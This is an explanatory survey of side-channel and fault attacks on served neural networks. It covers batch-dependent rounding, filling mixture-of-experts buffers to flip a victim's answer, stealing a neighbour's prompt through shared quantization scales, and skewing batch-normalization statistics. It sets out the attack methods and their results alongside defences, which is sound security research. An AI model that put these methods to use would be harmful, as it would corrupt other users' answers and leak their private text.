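# Side-channel attacks that change a neural network's outputs on chosen inputs

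## How a served model computes an answer, and what besides the input can change it

A neural network uses a very large set of fixed numbers, called weights, to compute an answer from an input such as an image or a piece of text. A served network runs on a computer that often handles requests from many customers at once. The number of other requests in progress, the way the processor rounds, and results left over from earlier work can all alter the arithmetic, occasionally enough to change the answer even when the input is the same. Security researchers have shown that an attacker can sometimes cause such a change on purpose, so that a victim who sends an ordinary input gets a wrong answer.

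### The path of a request

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the question goes to a serving system, the software and hardware that receive requests, run the model and return its outputs. The question waits in a queue until a scheduler groups it with other requests, often from unrelated people, into a batch that goes through the model in a single pass. The server then splits the outputs and sends each customer their own. As Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, this is safe only if no request can influence the result of another in the same batch.

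Most large models run on GPUs, processors that do many multiplications at once. A single request leaves much of a GPU idle, so operators batch requests together. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, measured a small language model producing a total of 845 tokens (words or fragments of words) per second with ten requests in progress and 931 with eleven.

A language model handles a request in two phases. During prefill it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. During decode it produces the answer one token per pass, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass. Requests can join and leave the batch between passes, a practice called continuous batching, so an answer several hundred tokens long may be computed in batches of many different sizes.

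In one pass, the numbers that represent each token go through a stack of layers, which mostly multiply them by weights and add up the products. An operation that combines many numbers into one, such as a sum or a maximum, is called a reduction, and a program that carries out one step of the computation on the GPU is called a kernel. The last layer produces the logits, which are raw scores for each class the model can assign or each token in its vocabulary. Mixtral-8×7B, an open model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. At "temperature zero", the server picks the token with the highest logit. At higher temperatures, it draws a token at random, with better odds for higher scores. People choose temperature zero when they want the same answer every time. It is also easier to reason about, because any change in the output must come from a change in the scores.

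### The answer as a function of three things

Write x for the input, θ for the weights, and s for the state of the system that runs the model. Then

answer = argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x, θ, s)

where fᵢ is the logit of class or token i, and argmax picks the i with the highest score. Textbooks leave out s. Researchers who study these effects put back whichever part of it concerns them. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, write f(x; h), where h is the hardware. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, write f(P, x), where P is the order in which the processor adds numbers together. Here s covers both, plus the size and contents of the batch, whatever the server has cached, and the physical condition of its memory. That last item is slightly awkward, because the weights sit in memory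 too. So θ stands for the weights that the operator installed, and damage to the stored copy counts as a change in s.

An attack, in the sense used here, is a change from a state s to another state s′ that flips the answer on an input x\* which the attacker has selected:

argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x\*, θ, s) ≠ argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x\*, θ, s′)

These side-channel attacks leave the input unchanged, bit for bit, whereas an input-space adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the model misclassifies it. The attacker also needs the model's scores to drift on a particular input. Scores drift on busy servers even without an attack, but Möller and colleagues note that ordinary numerical error affects random inputs.

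In a closely related kind of attack, the attacker exploits a small difference that already exists between two machines, without changing s. The attacker prepares the input or the model so that this difference is enough to change the answer.

### Why the order of addition matters

Some changes of state are crude, such as a corrupted weight. The subtlest comes from rounding, and it needs no malfunction at all.

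Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits, so the gaps between representable numbers widen as the numbers get bigger. Near 100,000,000, the gap, called a ULP ("unit in the last place"), is 8. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore gives 100,000,000, because the processor rounds the result to the nearest number it can represent.

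Now let a class score be the sum of 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1. In one order:

(100,000,000 + (−100,000,000)) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

In another:

(100,000,000 + 1) + (−100,000,000) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

If the only other class has a score of 0.5, this class ranks highest under the first order of addition but falls below the other class under the second. The input and weights are identical in both cases, and both sums follow the rules of the arithmetic. Rounded sums can differ when the same numbers are added in a different order, a property called floating-point non-associativity.

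The disagreement is usually much smaller than in that example and appears only several decimal places in. Möller and colleagues had two Nvidia GPUs sum the squared entries of a 100 by 100 matrix in which every entry was 0.01. The result should be exactly 1, but an A100 returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905. Shorter number formats make the disagreement larger, and many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between 1 and the next larger number is 1/128. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, their total of 0.0043 is just over half the gap, so adding it to 1 gives a result that rounds up to about 1.008. If the sum starts from 1, each small number is rounded away separately, which leaves 1. In 32-bit arithmetic the two orders agree.

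What would make a server change the order? Mostly the size of the batch. A kernel that has to compute a long sum can run through it in one go, or it can cut the sum into pieces, give the pieces to different parts of the GPU, and add the partial results at the end. Cutting keeps the processor busy when there are few requests; with many requests there is enough parallel work without it. So the kernel library selects a method by the shape of the data, and one customer's sums go through a different sequence of additions because other customers have arrived or left. Gond and colleagues stress that the neighbours' *values* play no part in this. Only the grouping changes. (That holds for rounding. Some model designs let the contents of neighbouring requests matter too, which is a much wider opening.)

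Thread timing can also change the order of addition. Some kernels let each thread add its partial result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, using atomic additions, so the order depends on which thread finishes first. Shanmugavelu and colleagues study this effect, chiefly in graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to other items. The effect seems to be minor in language models. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes a post in which the company Thinking Machines says that a typical language-model pass usually contains no atomic additions, and that answers vary mainly because load, and with it batch size, varies. Gond and colleagues likewise report that the kernels in a language model's forward pass don't use atomic reductions. A result about thread timing in graph networks therefore doesn't carry over to chatbots without further evidence. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic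 Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), on the open-source serving program SGLang, describes another source of variation, a cache that reuses work from earlier prompts.

### Small margins

Rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change the answer. Whether they do depends on the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. Suppose a change of state can move any logit by at most δ. The highest logit may fall by δ while the second-highest rises by δ, so the answer can change only if the margin is 2δ or less. An attacker can therefore try to increase δ, or to find or create a case with a small margin.

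Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested this on a very simple classifier, which adds up 1,000 products and checks whether the total is above or below zero. For inputs exactly on the boundary, reordering the additions in 64-bit arithmetic moved the total by up to about three billionths in either direction. When they shifted the inputs off the boundary in steps of one trillionth, the classification flipped less often, and by step 2,400 no ordering they tried flipped it. In a thousand GPU runs without deliberate reordering, flips had already stopped at step 700. Inputs far enough from the boundary are therefore safe from this kind of disturbance. But repeated runs on one's own machine understate the danger, since the researchers note that a misclassification may appear as rarely as once in a thousand identical runs.

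A language model makes a choice for every token, while a classifier makes only one per input, so a long answer has hundreds or thousands of points where the margin between the top two candidates may be narrow. Yuan and colleagues show an example in which two runs diverge. In one, "know" has a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" leads with 46.65% against 46.64%. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time, then again under a realistic load. The outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference and almost nowhere after it, because every later token depends on the ones before.

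Often only the wording changes, but sometimes the correctness of the answer does too. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at temperature zero under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In bfloat16, its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The variation disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic. This is evidence that system state can change the substance of answers, but because nobody was trying to control the changes, it does not yet show that an attacker can choose which inputs are affected.

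The same reasoning applies to any decision with a threshold, where the margin is the distance to that threshold. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026), which proposes a monitor that checks a model's responses against the operator's policy, acknowledges that a verdict very close to its threshold can change with the batch.

Some attacks can work even when the margin is large. Flipping a bit in the exponent of a stored number can multiply it by an enormous factor, and if the server returns a cached answer to someone else's question, that answer doesn't depend on the victim's logits.

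### What "side channel" means here

In most security writing, a side channel leaks information. Akinsanya and Brennan define this formally in *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks*. Running a network returns a result and some observables, such as the execution time, and a side channel exists if those observables let an outsider tell one group of inputs from another. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks that read a network's secrets from power use or electromagnetic emissions, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) define side-channel attacks as passive, meaning that the adversary observes without interfering. Attacks that induce errors are a separate category, called fault attacks.

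By that standard, much of what follows is fault injection, and Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) call their own attack in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* "deterministic fault injection". Here "side channel" has a wider meaning, an unintended path between parties through the system's implementation, and the focus is mainly on paths through which one party influences another's output. The wider meaning is useful because the same path can often both leak information and change outputs. *Quantamination* (2026) describes a leak of one user's data to others through number formats whose scale the server computes from the whole batch. Because that scale depends on everyone's data, it can also shift everyone's results. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) raises the possibility that an attacker could infer a provider's hardware, batch size or load from small variations in its answers.

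### Where the attacker stands

The attacks assume very different kinds of access, and most of the argument over how realistic they are is about this.

An attacker who shares a batch is another customer, who sends requests that the scheduler may group with the victim's. Hayes and colleagues assume that their attacker is always in the victim's batch, controls every other place in it and the order, and sees the logits. *Language Model Security Modules* assumes a weaker attacker, who sends many requests at once and varies their lengths to influence how the server forms batches.

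An attacker who shares a processor or memory with the model runs programs on the same machine, as cloud tenants do, and doesn't need to send the model anything. In Shanmugavelu and colleagues' work, the attacker multiplies large matrices on the victim's GPU, which disturbs the order in which the victim's threads finish. An attacker who shares memory may instead try to corrupt the stored weights.

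The attacker may also be the one who sends the input. Möller and colleagues cite their group's earlier work on inputs built to get different predictions from different software libraries. This attacker has to get the input to the victim's system but doesn't need access to the server itself.

Finally, the attacker may supply the model, for example by uploading it to a public repository that the victim downloads from. This is the most powerful position, because the attacker can create the small margin, or a path between requests, where none existed. An attacker can also combine it with the other positions. In the attack by Küchler and colleagues, the attacker first tampers with the model's structure and later, as a customer, sends a request that joins a batch and triggers the hidden mechanism.

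### What "deterministic" means

Most parts of a chatbot are deterministic, in the sense that the same conditions always produce the same result. People call chatbots nondeterministic because the same prompt can bring different answers even at temperature zero. Gond and colleagues found that most of the kernels in question always add numbers in the same order for data of a given shape. But the shape varies, and the customer can't see it. The service looks random from outside because one of its inputs, s, is hidden.

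If a change recurs whenever its conditions do, an attacker can look for it offline, on a copy of the system, and then reproduce it by recreating the conditions. Where thread timing is involved, nobody can restore the conditions completely, so the attacker can only make the change more likely. Küchler and colleagues make a similar distinction within their own attack. Once the trigger has fired, a model tampered with to copy one user's data into another's place in the batch is certain to do so, while one tampered with to push the victim's answer in some direction, such as towards a refusal, succeeds only with some probability.

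A deterministic attack can also depend on conditions that are hard to arrange. Hayes and colleagues could fill all seven of the other places in a batch of eight. On a public server, other users' inputs would take some of those places, so an attack that always works in the laboratory might succeed only occasionally.

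## Filling the expert buffers of a mixture-of-experts model

When rounding changes an answer on a busy server, only the number and grouping of the neighbouring requests matter. In some mixture-of-experts models, the text of those requests also matters, because each expert has room for a limited number of tokens. An attacker who picks the right text can fill the space that a victim's request needs. Hayes and colleagues demonstrated this on a modified copy of Mixtral.

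### How the router assigns tokens

An ordinary layer applies the same weights to every token. A mixture-of-experts layer contains n smaller networks, called experts, and a router that scores every expert for each token. The layer runs only the k highest-scoring experts (top-k routing) and adds their outputs, weighted by score. Mixtral-8×7B has eight experts per layer and runs two for each token, so it uses only about 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters per token. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a larger open model, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion.

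Routers don't spread tokens evenly. In OLMoE, another open model, He, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Aware Inference*, found experts that received more than seven times the average number of tokens. If the experts sit on different GPUs, all the others have to wait for the busiest one. A designer can prevent this by giving each expert a buffer with a fixed number of places. Hayes and colleagues use this formula for its size:

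capacity = round(kCBT/n)

B is the number of requests in the batch and T is the number of tokens in each, so each expert would receive kBT/n tokens if the load were perfectly even. An expert's capacity is this even share multiplied by the capacity factor, C. At C = 1, any unevenness makes some expert overflow. At C = n/k, overflow is impossible because each expert can hold all BT tokens in the batch and a token takes at most one place at any expert.

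When an expert's buffer is full, some implementations send the token to another expert and others drop it. A dropped token remains in the victim's text, but it skips that expert's computation and continues to the next layer through a residual connection, a path that carries a layer's input around the layer.

### Four tokens and two experts

Hayes and colleagues attack a common method that they call "vanilla" routing. The server goes through the batch from the first token to the last and gives each one a place at its highest-scoring expert. Then it goes through the batch again for the second choices, and so on up to the kth.

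Their example has two requests of two tokens each and two experts with room for two tokens each. Suppose the router ranks expert 1 first for all four tokens. The first request's tokens fill expert 1, and the server drops the second request's tokens. If the first request had contained different text, which the router sent to expert 2, expert 1 would have processed both of the second request's tokens, even though the second request and the model's weights were the same.

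Being first in the batch only partly protects a request. Suppose k is 2, and expert 2 is the second choice for the first request's opening token but the first choice for both tokens of the second request. The server assigns all first choices before any second choices, so the second request fills expert 2's buffer, and expert 2 doesn't process the opening token.

### The experiment on Mixtral

Mixtral's standard implementation sets no buffer limit, and Hayes and colleagues confirmed that their attack fails on it. They therefore added vanilla routing and a limit of 38 tokens per expert, which corresponds to C = 1.6. The victim's 12-token prompt, "Solve the following equation: 1+1=", came last in a batch of eight, after seven attacker requests of the same length, so the attacker controlled 84 of the 96 tokens.

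The model initially gave "2" a probability of 25.9% and "1" about 20%, a small gap of roughly 0.25 in the logits. The researchers attributed the small gap to their use of a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and to the lack of worked examples in the prompt. Adding the limit did not by itself change the answer.

The attacker uses random search, which doesn't require knowledge of the model's weights. They start with random tokens in the seven requests, replace five tokens in each, run the batch, and measure the gap between the model's output for "2" and its output for the highest-scoring alternative. They keep the new tokens if the gap has shrunk and otherwise restore the old ones, repeating the process for up to 1,000 rounds.

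Before the search began, the second expert was already full, with 37 tokens of the attacker's random text and one victim token. At round 60 the attacker's tokens filled all 38 places and the server dropped the victim's token. The dropped token and the routing changes it caused in later layers made "1" the most likely answer. Since random text had nearly filled the expert, a limit this tight probably drops tokens in ordinary traffic too, and the search only had to make the server drop one that mattered.

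In a second test, the researchers gave the attacker access to the model's internals and a limit of 20 tokens. The goal was to deny the victim one chosen expert in the first mixture-of-experts layer, regardless of the effect on the answer. That expert initially processed six of the victim's 12 tokens, and within 28 rounds it processed none.

Hayes and colleagues also repeated the first attack with different limits:

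| Capacity as a share of the batch's tokens | Capacity factor C | Did the answer become wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | No |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | No |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | No |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | No |

The table shows where random search failed on one prompt, so it doesn't establish 0.5 as a safety threshold. Hayes and colleagues expect random search to be extremely inefficient compared with methods that use the model's gradients. The arithmetic rules out a dropped token only in the last row.

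Position mattered as the routing method would suggest. With the victim's prompt first in the batch, the search produced no error.

To see whether the attack also works on prompts the attacker hasn't rehearsed, Hayes and colleagues batched the seven finished requests with two other addition problems. The probability of the correct token fell in both cases, by 1.8% and 1.5%, but only one answer became wrong. Since the disturbance was about the same, the margin presumably decided the outcome. The test used only two prompts from the same template, and the researchers call the evidence anecdotal. Still, an attacker on a public service would depend on this kind of transfer, for example by blocking the experts that a model tends to use for arithmetic or translation.

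### How far this is from a real server

Hayes and colleagues let the attacker control seven of the eight places. They call this a toy setting and say it is unclear whether the attack is a practical risk.

Filling one expert's buffer takes a fraction kC/n of the batch's tokens, which is the expert's capacity divided by the number of tokens in the batch. For Mixtral with C = 1.25, this is about 31%. In principle, three of eight equally long requests could be enough if they came before the victim's and the router sent most of their tokens to the same expert. Whether anyone can write such text is an open question, since the experiments kept the attacker's share fixed. In a model with 128 experts that uses eight per token, the share drops to about 8%, but losing one expert probably does less damage because each token still has seven others.

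The attack is also harder to carry out during decode. The experiment runs during prefill, when every request adds all its tokens to the batch at once. To make up a noticeable share of the batch during decode, an attacker needs many simultaneous requests and must keep them running until the answer is finished.

The limit is also unattractive to an operator because it can reduce accuracy even without an attacker. In tests by He and colleagues, average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell from 64.0% without a limit to 55.1% with C = 1.5 and the latest tokens dropped first. A service with settings close to those of the Mixtral experiment might therefore perform noticeably worse in ordinary use, and Hayes and colleagues concede that their limit of 38 would almost certainly harm performance on longer inputs.

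### Defences and their costs

Removing the capacity limit ends the attack, but the operator must then have enough hardware for the busiest expert or let the other experts wait for it. *Mixture-of-Experts Serving* describes a DeepSeek-V3 deployment that spreads 256 experts over 320 GPUs during decode, with one expert per GPU and the remaining GPUs holding extra copies of the busiest experts. The operator recomputes this arrangement periodically, for instance every ten minutes. Raising the capacity factor is a compromise that makes buffers harder to fill but leaves more buffer space unused in normal operation.

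Randomising the order of the batch takes almost no computation and stops the attacker from controlling positions in it, but in a batch of eight the victim is still last one time in eight. The random order also adds another hidden source of variation, so the same prompt may get different answers even when it is batched with the same other prompts. For sensitive requests, Hayes and colleagues suggest running the model twice with different orders and investigating if the outputs differ greatly, which doubles the computation for those requests.

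The researchers also propose drawing experts at random, with odds set by the router's scores, instead of always taking the top k. The attacker then can't be sure which buffers to fill, but every answer the customer gets is subject to randomness, even at temperature zero. The random search failed against each of these measures, but the researchers claim no guarantee for any measure that keeps the buffer limit.

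To make the model faster, He and colleagues drop the tokens with the lowest router scores instead of the last ones in the batch. At C = 1.5 this kept average accuracy at 63.1%, and on OLMoE it made the mixture-of-experts layers 30% faster for a loss of 0.9%. A token's position in the batch no longer affects whether it is dropped, but the other text in the batch still does, because an attacker's high-scoring tokens can displace a victim's lower-scoring ones.

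Ranking tokens across a batch can also leak them. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) attacked expert-choice routing, in which each expert takes the highest-scoring tokens in the batch. They recovered 996 of 1,000 secret words from the first two layers of a modified Mixtral. They assumed full knowledge of the model and control over the batch, and judged the attack infeasible against real systems for now.

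### Do servers still drop tokens?

In 2024 Hayes and colleagues wrote that developers train and deploy many mixture-of-experts models with order-dependent routing and finite buffers. Later documents mostly suggest that this is not how models are served, at least for open models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the model drops no tokens in training or inference. In 2025 He and colleagues observed that existing models often run without dropping tokens at inference, and so saw a chance to gain speed by reintroducing it. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) addresses overloaded experts through better placement, extra copies, and load balancing as the server sends tokens out. An example AWS configuration for a layer of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, sets no capacity factor and includes the comment "Full capacity, no token dropping".

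Software for building and training models still offers dropping as an option. NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts package* drops nothing by default but lets the user set a capacity factor. The code in the Kempner Institute's *Capacity and dispatch* does the same, and the document gives 1.25 as the classic setting. Google's MaxText library can run with or without dropping, and its guide, *Mixture of Experts (MoE) Configuration*, gives 1.0 to 1.25 as the common range for dropping. Those values lie between the 0.8 and 1.6 at which the attack on Mixtral worked. An operator who kept such a setting when moving a model from training to a public service could be exposed, but these documents don't show what companies do with closed models.

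Without a limit, an overloaded expert causes delay instead of a wrong answer, and attackers can exploit this delay too. In *Trigger the Straggler* (2026), the attacker supplies a model whose poisoned router sends over 92% of the token assignments from inputs with a secret trigger to a few chosen experts. On a live server, these inputs raised the slowest waiting times for a first token by 43% and cut throughput by 14% compared with ordinary traffic.

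Dropless routing isn't perfectly independent of the batch either. If an expert only just makes the top k, a rounding difference could replace it with another. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports how many distinct answers models gave when only the surrounding batch changed. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without experts gave one, a 14-billion-parameter model without experts gave two, a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model also gave two, and GPT-OSS-20B averaged 3.8. Changed routing is a plausible explanation, but it is unconfirmed because the models differ in size and family and there is no record of which experts ran.

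### Routing that depends on the batch by design

Dropping has become less common, but researchers are developing other methods that let the other tokens in a batch influence a token's experts, again for speed. During decoding, a mixture-of-experts layer spends most of its time fetching expert weights from memory. In *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculate that a batch of 16 tokens in Qwen3, which has 128 experts per layer and uses eight per token, needs about 82 different experts if the load is even. Their method guarantees each token only its few top-ranked experts. It fills the token's remaining places with the best-ranked experts among those the server must load anyway for other tokens in the batch.

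With three guaranteed experts, this cut the time spent in these layers of the 30-billion-parameter model by 39%. Accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 80.0%, against 80.4% with normal routing. With the three guaranteed experts alone, it was 51.2%, so the other 28.8 points came from experts that were in memory because of the neighbours. A hostile neighbour might try to lower the victim's accuracy towards 51.2% by sending text that loads few useful experts. Oncescu and colleagues did not test this, but their results suggest that guaranteeing more experts would be a simple protection. With five, the model scored 80.6% without using experts loaded for the rest of the batch, though the time saving fell to 23%.

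*BASE* (Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri, 2026) drops the guarantee. Its server loads a fixed number of experts for the whole batch, choosing those whose removal it predicts would change the layer's outputs most, summed over all tokens. If a token's expert isn't loaded, the server substitutes the next-best one that is. In the paper's illustration, with five tokens and room for three experts, the server loads one expert that is no token's first choice and leaves out at least two first choices. A victim could therefore lose even its most important expert if its neighbours' tokens depend heavily on others.

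Operators have an incentive to adopt such methods because they can increase throughput. With looser budgets, Abbasi and colleagues report 22 to 60% higher throughput at accuracy within 0.4 points of normal. They tested their method in vLLM, a widely used serving program, and Oncescu and colleagues built theirs into SGLang. Neither experiment is evidence that a public service routes tokens this way today, but an operator who turned on either method would again let one customer's text affect which experts process another's.

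## Quantization scales and normalization statistics shared across a batch

One customer's request can also affect another's answer in models without mixture-of-experts layers, if the server computes a statistic over the whole batch and applies it to every request. Some servers use the largest and smallest values in the batch to decide how coarsely to round all the values. Some image classifiers subtract the batch's average from every request's values.

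### One rounding step for everyone

Activations are the numbers that a layer computes from an input and passes to the next layer. A server that stores them in 8 bits instead of 16 or 32 uses less memory and multiplies faster, but 8 bits can distinguish only 256 values. Quantization is the conversion to such a coarse set. In static quantization, the operator fixes the set in advance, using sample data. In dynamic quantization, the server chooses it during each pass from the activations it has just computed. Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Leak Your Data Across the Batch*, give this formula for 8-bit integers:

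scale = (max − min) / 255

The scale is the distance between neighbouring values in the set. The server divides each activation by the scale, shifts the result so that the smallest activation becomes about 0, and rounds it to a whole number from 0 to 255.

Security depends on which activations count towards the maximum and minimum. With per-token scales, the server computes each token's scale from that token's activations alone. With a per-tensor scale, it computes one scale from the whole tensor, the block of numbers that holds every request in the batch.

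Suppose a victim's activations lie between −1 and 1. Quantized alone, they have a scale of 2/255, or about 0.008, and an activation of 0.3 becomes 0.298. If a co-tenant's request with activations of −100 and 100 joins the batch, a per-tensor scale rises to 200/255, or about 0.78. Every victim activation between about −0.39 and 0.39, including the 0.3, is then less than half a step from zero and rounds to zero. The rest become −0.78 or 0.78, so the victim's request is left with three distinct values. With per-token scales, the outliers would reduce precision only for the co-tenant's own tokens.

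The same outliers do much less harm in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that many language-model servers use, because floating-point numbers are more closely spaced near zero. If the server scales the largest activation to 448, the largest number in a common version of FP8, the co-tenant's arrival changes the rounded value of the victim's 0.3 from about 0.286 to about 0.307. An attacker would have to rely on many small shifts and a narrow margin.

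### What limits a neighbour's outliers

An attacker who can only send text can't set activations directly, and has to find tokens that the model's weights turn into large activations. Most language models also rescale each token's activations to a standard size before the large matrix multiplications. If the squares of d activations average 1, none of them can be larger than √d, which is 64 for a layer with 4,096 activations. The model's learned multipliers can then raise that limit, but the attacker doesn't control them.

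A neighbour's outliers make the scale less coarse if the victim's request has outliers of its own. If the request already contains activations of −60 and 60, for example, a neighbour's −100 and 100 make the scale less than twice as coarse. Foerster and colleagues note that activations in large language models commonly vary widely in size. A hundredfold jump like the one in the illustration is therefore probably rare.

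An attacker needs to control only a small part of the batch. A single extreme activation can set the maximum for the whole batch, however large it is, whereas filling an expert's buffer takes a sizeable share of all the tokens.

### Which serving programs share a scale

Foerster and colleagues surveyed the main serving programs in April 2026. In the table, "by default" describes what an operator gets after turning on activation quantization and changing nothing else. It doesn't mean that the program quantizes activations without being told to.

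| Program | Setting | Format | One scale for the whole batch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Online FP8 quantization | FP8 | Yes, by default |
| SGLang | Per-tensor option from the torchao library | FP8 | Yes, if the operator selects it |
| ONNX Runtime | Dynamic quantization function | 8-bit integer | Yes, by default |
| PyTorch | Per-tensor quantization observer | FP8 or 8-bit integer | Yes, by default |
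| vLLM | Models prepared with the llm-compressor tool | FP8 or 8-bit integer | No |
| SGLang | Built-in 8-bit modes and torchao's per-row option | FP8 or 8-bit integer | No |
| DeepSpeed | ZeroQuant | 8-bit integer | No |

ONNX Runtime and PyTorch are general-purpose, and their integer quantization is older than the per-token designs made for language models. Among the language-model servers, the exposure is mostly in FP8. These defaults can change with any release, so operators have to check the version they use. The survey doesn't show how many public services run with the exposed settings.

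### Reading a neighbour's text through the scale

Foerster and colleagues used the shared scale to steal text from another user's request, and they call the effect "Quantamination". In their experiments, the batch holds one request from the attacker and one from the victim. During decode, each pass processes one token from each request. The victim's token helps set the scale, which slightly changes the rounding of the attacker's activations and so the attacker's output. The attacker records the log probability of the top token in that output.

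The attacker then runs a copy of the model, pairing the same token of their own with a guess at the victim's token. They try one guess after another until the result matches the recorded number to within a millionth. To save time, they start with the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability of coming next. After finding one token, they use it to predict the following one.

The researchers ran this on three small models with secrets of up to 20 tokens, 100 times for each combination of model and text, and stopped any run that took over four hours.

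| Model (parameters) | Source of the secret text | Runs finished | Tokens recovered in finished runs | Average guesses per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (1 million) | Children's stories | 100 | 100% | 424 |
| TinyStories (1 million) | Wikipedia | 12 | 99.6% | 8,095 |
| TinyStories (1 million) | News | 8 | 100% | 7,489 |
| Pythia (70 million) | Wikipedia | 96 | 99.6% | 1,343 |
| SmolLM2 (135 million) | Wikipedia | 88 | 100% | 985 |

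The recovery rates exclude runs that timed out. The smallest model was trained on children's stories, and about nine in ten of its runs on other kinds of text timed out. This may matter less in a real attack, because the model generates the text during decode and a copy of the model should predict that text easily. Random guessing would take about 25,000 tries per token.

For a closed model, the attacker would have to make the guesses through the provider's public interface, fill many batches with their own requests, and reproduce their earlier output exactly. Larger batches also add noise, although the attacker could fill the other places in the batch with copies of one request.

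The attack also identified images of handwritten digits, but only when the attacker had the exact image among their candidates. With that image included, the attack succeeded in every trial on two deep networks and in at least eight out of ten trials on a shallow one. When the researchers removed the victim's image from the candidates, the attacker guessed the digit correctly only 10 to 16% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

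A live service is much noisier than these experiments. Foerster and colleagues sent the prompt "Hello my name is" 20 times at temperature zero to a Llama model through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various providers. The log probabilities of the first three output tokens varied between attempts, possibly because of different hardware or software, or because a provider adjusts how it picks tokens even at temperature zero. An attack that depends on matching a number to within a millionth may fail under such variation, and the researchers did not try one on the service.

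All of these results are about leakage. The researchers point out that the attacker's text also affects the scale that the server applies to the victim. This suggests that an attacker could change the victim's answer in the same way, but the researchers measured only the effect on the attacker's output.

### Neighbours that change a label

Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) later supplied part of the missing evidence in *Same Text, Different Prediction*. They trained text classifiers and tested whether the label of a fixed text changed when they swapped the other texts in its batch. They kept the batch size and padded text length the same, so only the content of the other texts differed.

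With dynamic 8-bit integers and one scale per batch, the swap changed some labels in classifiers built on the early language models GPT-2 and BERT. For the GPT-2 classifiers, the label changed in 8 of 384 comparisons (2.1%) with eight texts in the batch, 10 (2.6%) with 64, and 14 (3.7%) with 256. The largest shift in a logit was 1.32. For the BERT classifiers, at most one label in 192 changed in any setting. The GPT-2 classifiers in this test add up a score for every token under each possible label, so small errors accumulate over the length of the text, whereas the BERT classifiers use the output at a single position.

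The controls point clearly to the scale as the cause. When Kasa and colleagues used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, or integers with a scale fixed in advance, the same swaps left the output identical bit for bit. They also ran a BERT classifier in ONNX Runtime on two Android phones, where the swap changed the probabilities for all 64 test texts, by at most about half a percentage point, but didn't change any labels.

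One text can therefore change the model's answer to another text in the same batch through a shared scale. These experiments did not include a deliberate attack. The neighbouring texts were ordinary and changed 2 to 4% of labels, and an attacker who searched for text with extreme activations would presumably change more. The classifiers were also small and ran with 8-bit integers on an ordinary processor. The result may not carry over to a large chatbot in FP8, where outliers do less damage to small values.

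### Removing the shared scale

Per-token scales close this path completely, because a neighbour's activations no longer affect how the victim's are quantized. The parts of a GPU have to wait for one another to find the maximum over a whole batch, but they can find each token's maximum independently. Foerster and colleagues report that per-token scales can therefore be faster, as well as more accurate, and that they are already standard for 8-bit integers in language-model servers. To use them for FP8 in vLLM, an operator has to prepare the model with llm-compressor instead of using the online setting.

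A scale fixed in advance also works, and Kasa and colleagues found that it preserved quality in their tests. But the server must clip any activation outside the expected range, so dynamic scales are usually more accurate on varied inputs. An automated check for mixing between requests could, in principle, find a shared scale before the model is deployed.

With either remedy, the size of the batch can still affect rounding.

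### Batch statistics in image classifiers

In image classification, researchers have shown that an attacker can choose both the victim and the wrong answer. The path here is batch normalization, a step in many image networks that rescales each feature the network computes:

output = (z − μ) / σ

Here z is the value of a feature for one image, μ is the feature's mean, and σ is its standard deviation. The network then applies a learned multiplier and offset. In normal use, μ and σ are constants from training, so the output for one image doesn't depend on the others.

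The constants fit badly when the images differ from the training data, for example because of fog or a noisy camera. Test-time adaptation tries to correct this by adjusting the model to the incoming images without using labels. The simplest method recomputes μ and σ from the current batch. Other methods also update some of the weights, for instance to make the model's predictions on the batch more confident. Both steps can improve accuracy considerably, but they also make each answer depend on other users' images.

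Suppose 190 images in a batch of 200, including the victim's, average 0 for some feature, and the victim's image has a value of 0.3, slightly above average. If an attacker supplies the other ten images with a value of 10 each, the mean rises to 0.5, and the victim's image is now below average. The attacker's images also increase σ. Changes like these, repeated through dozens of layers, can give the victim's image a different label.

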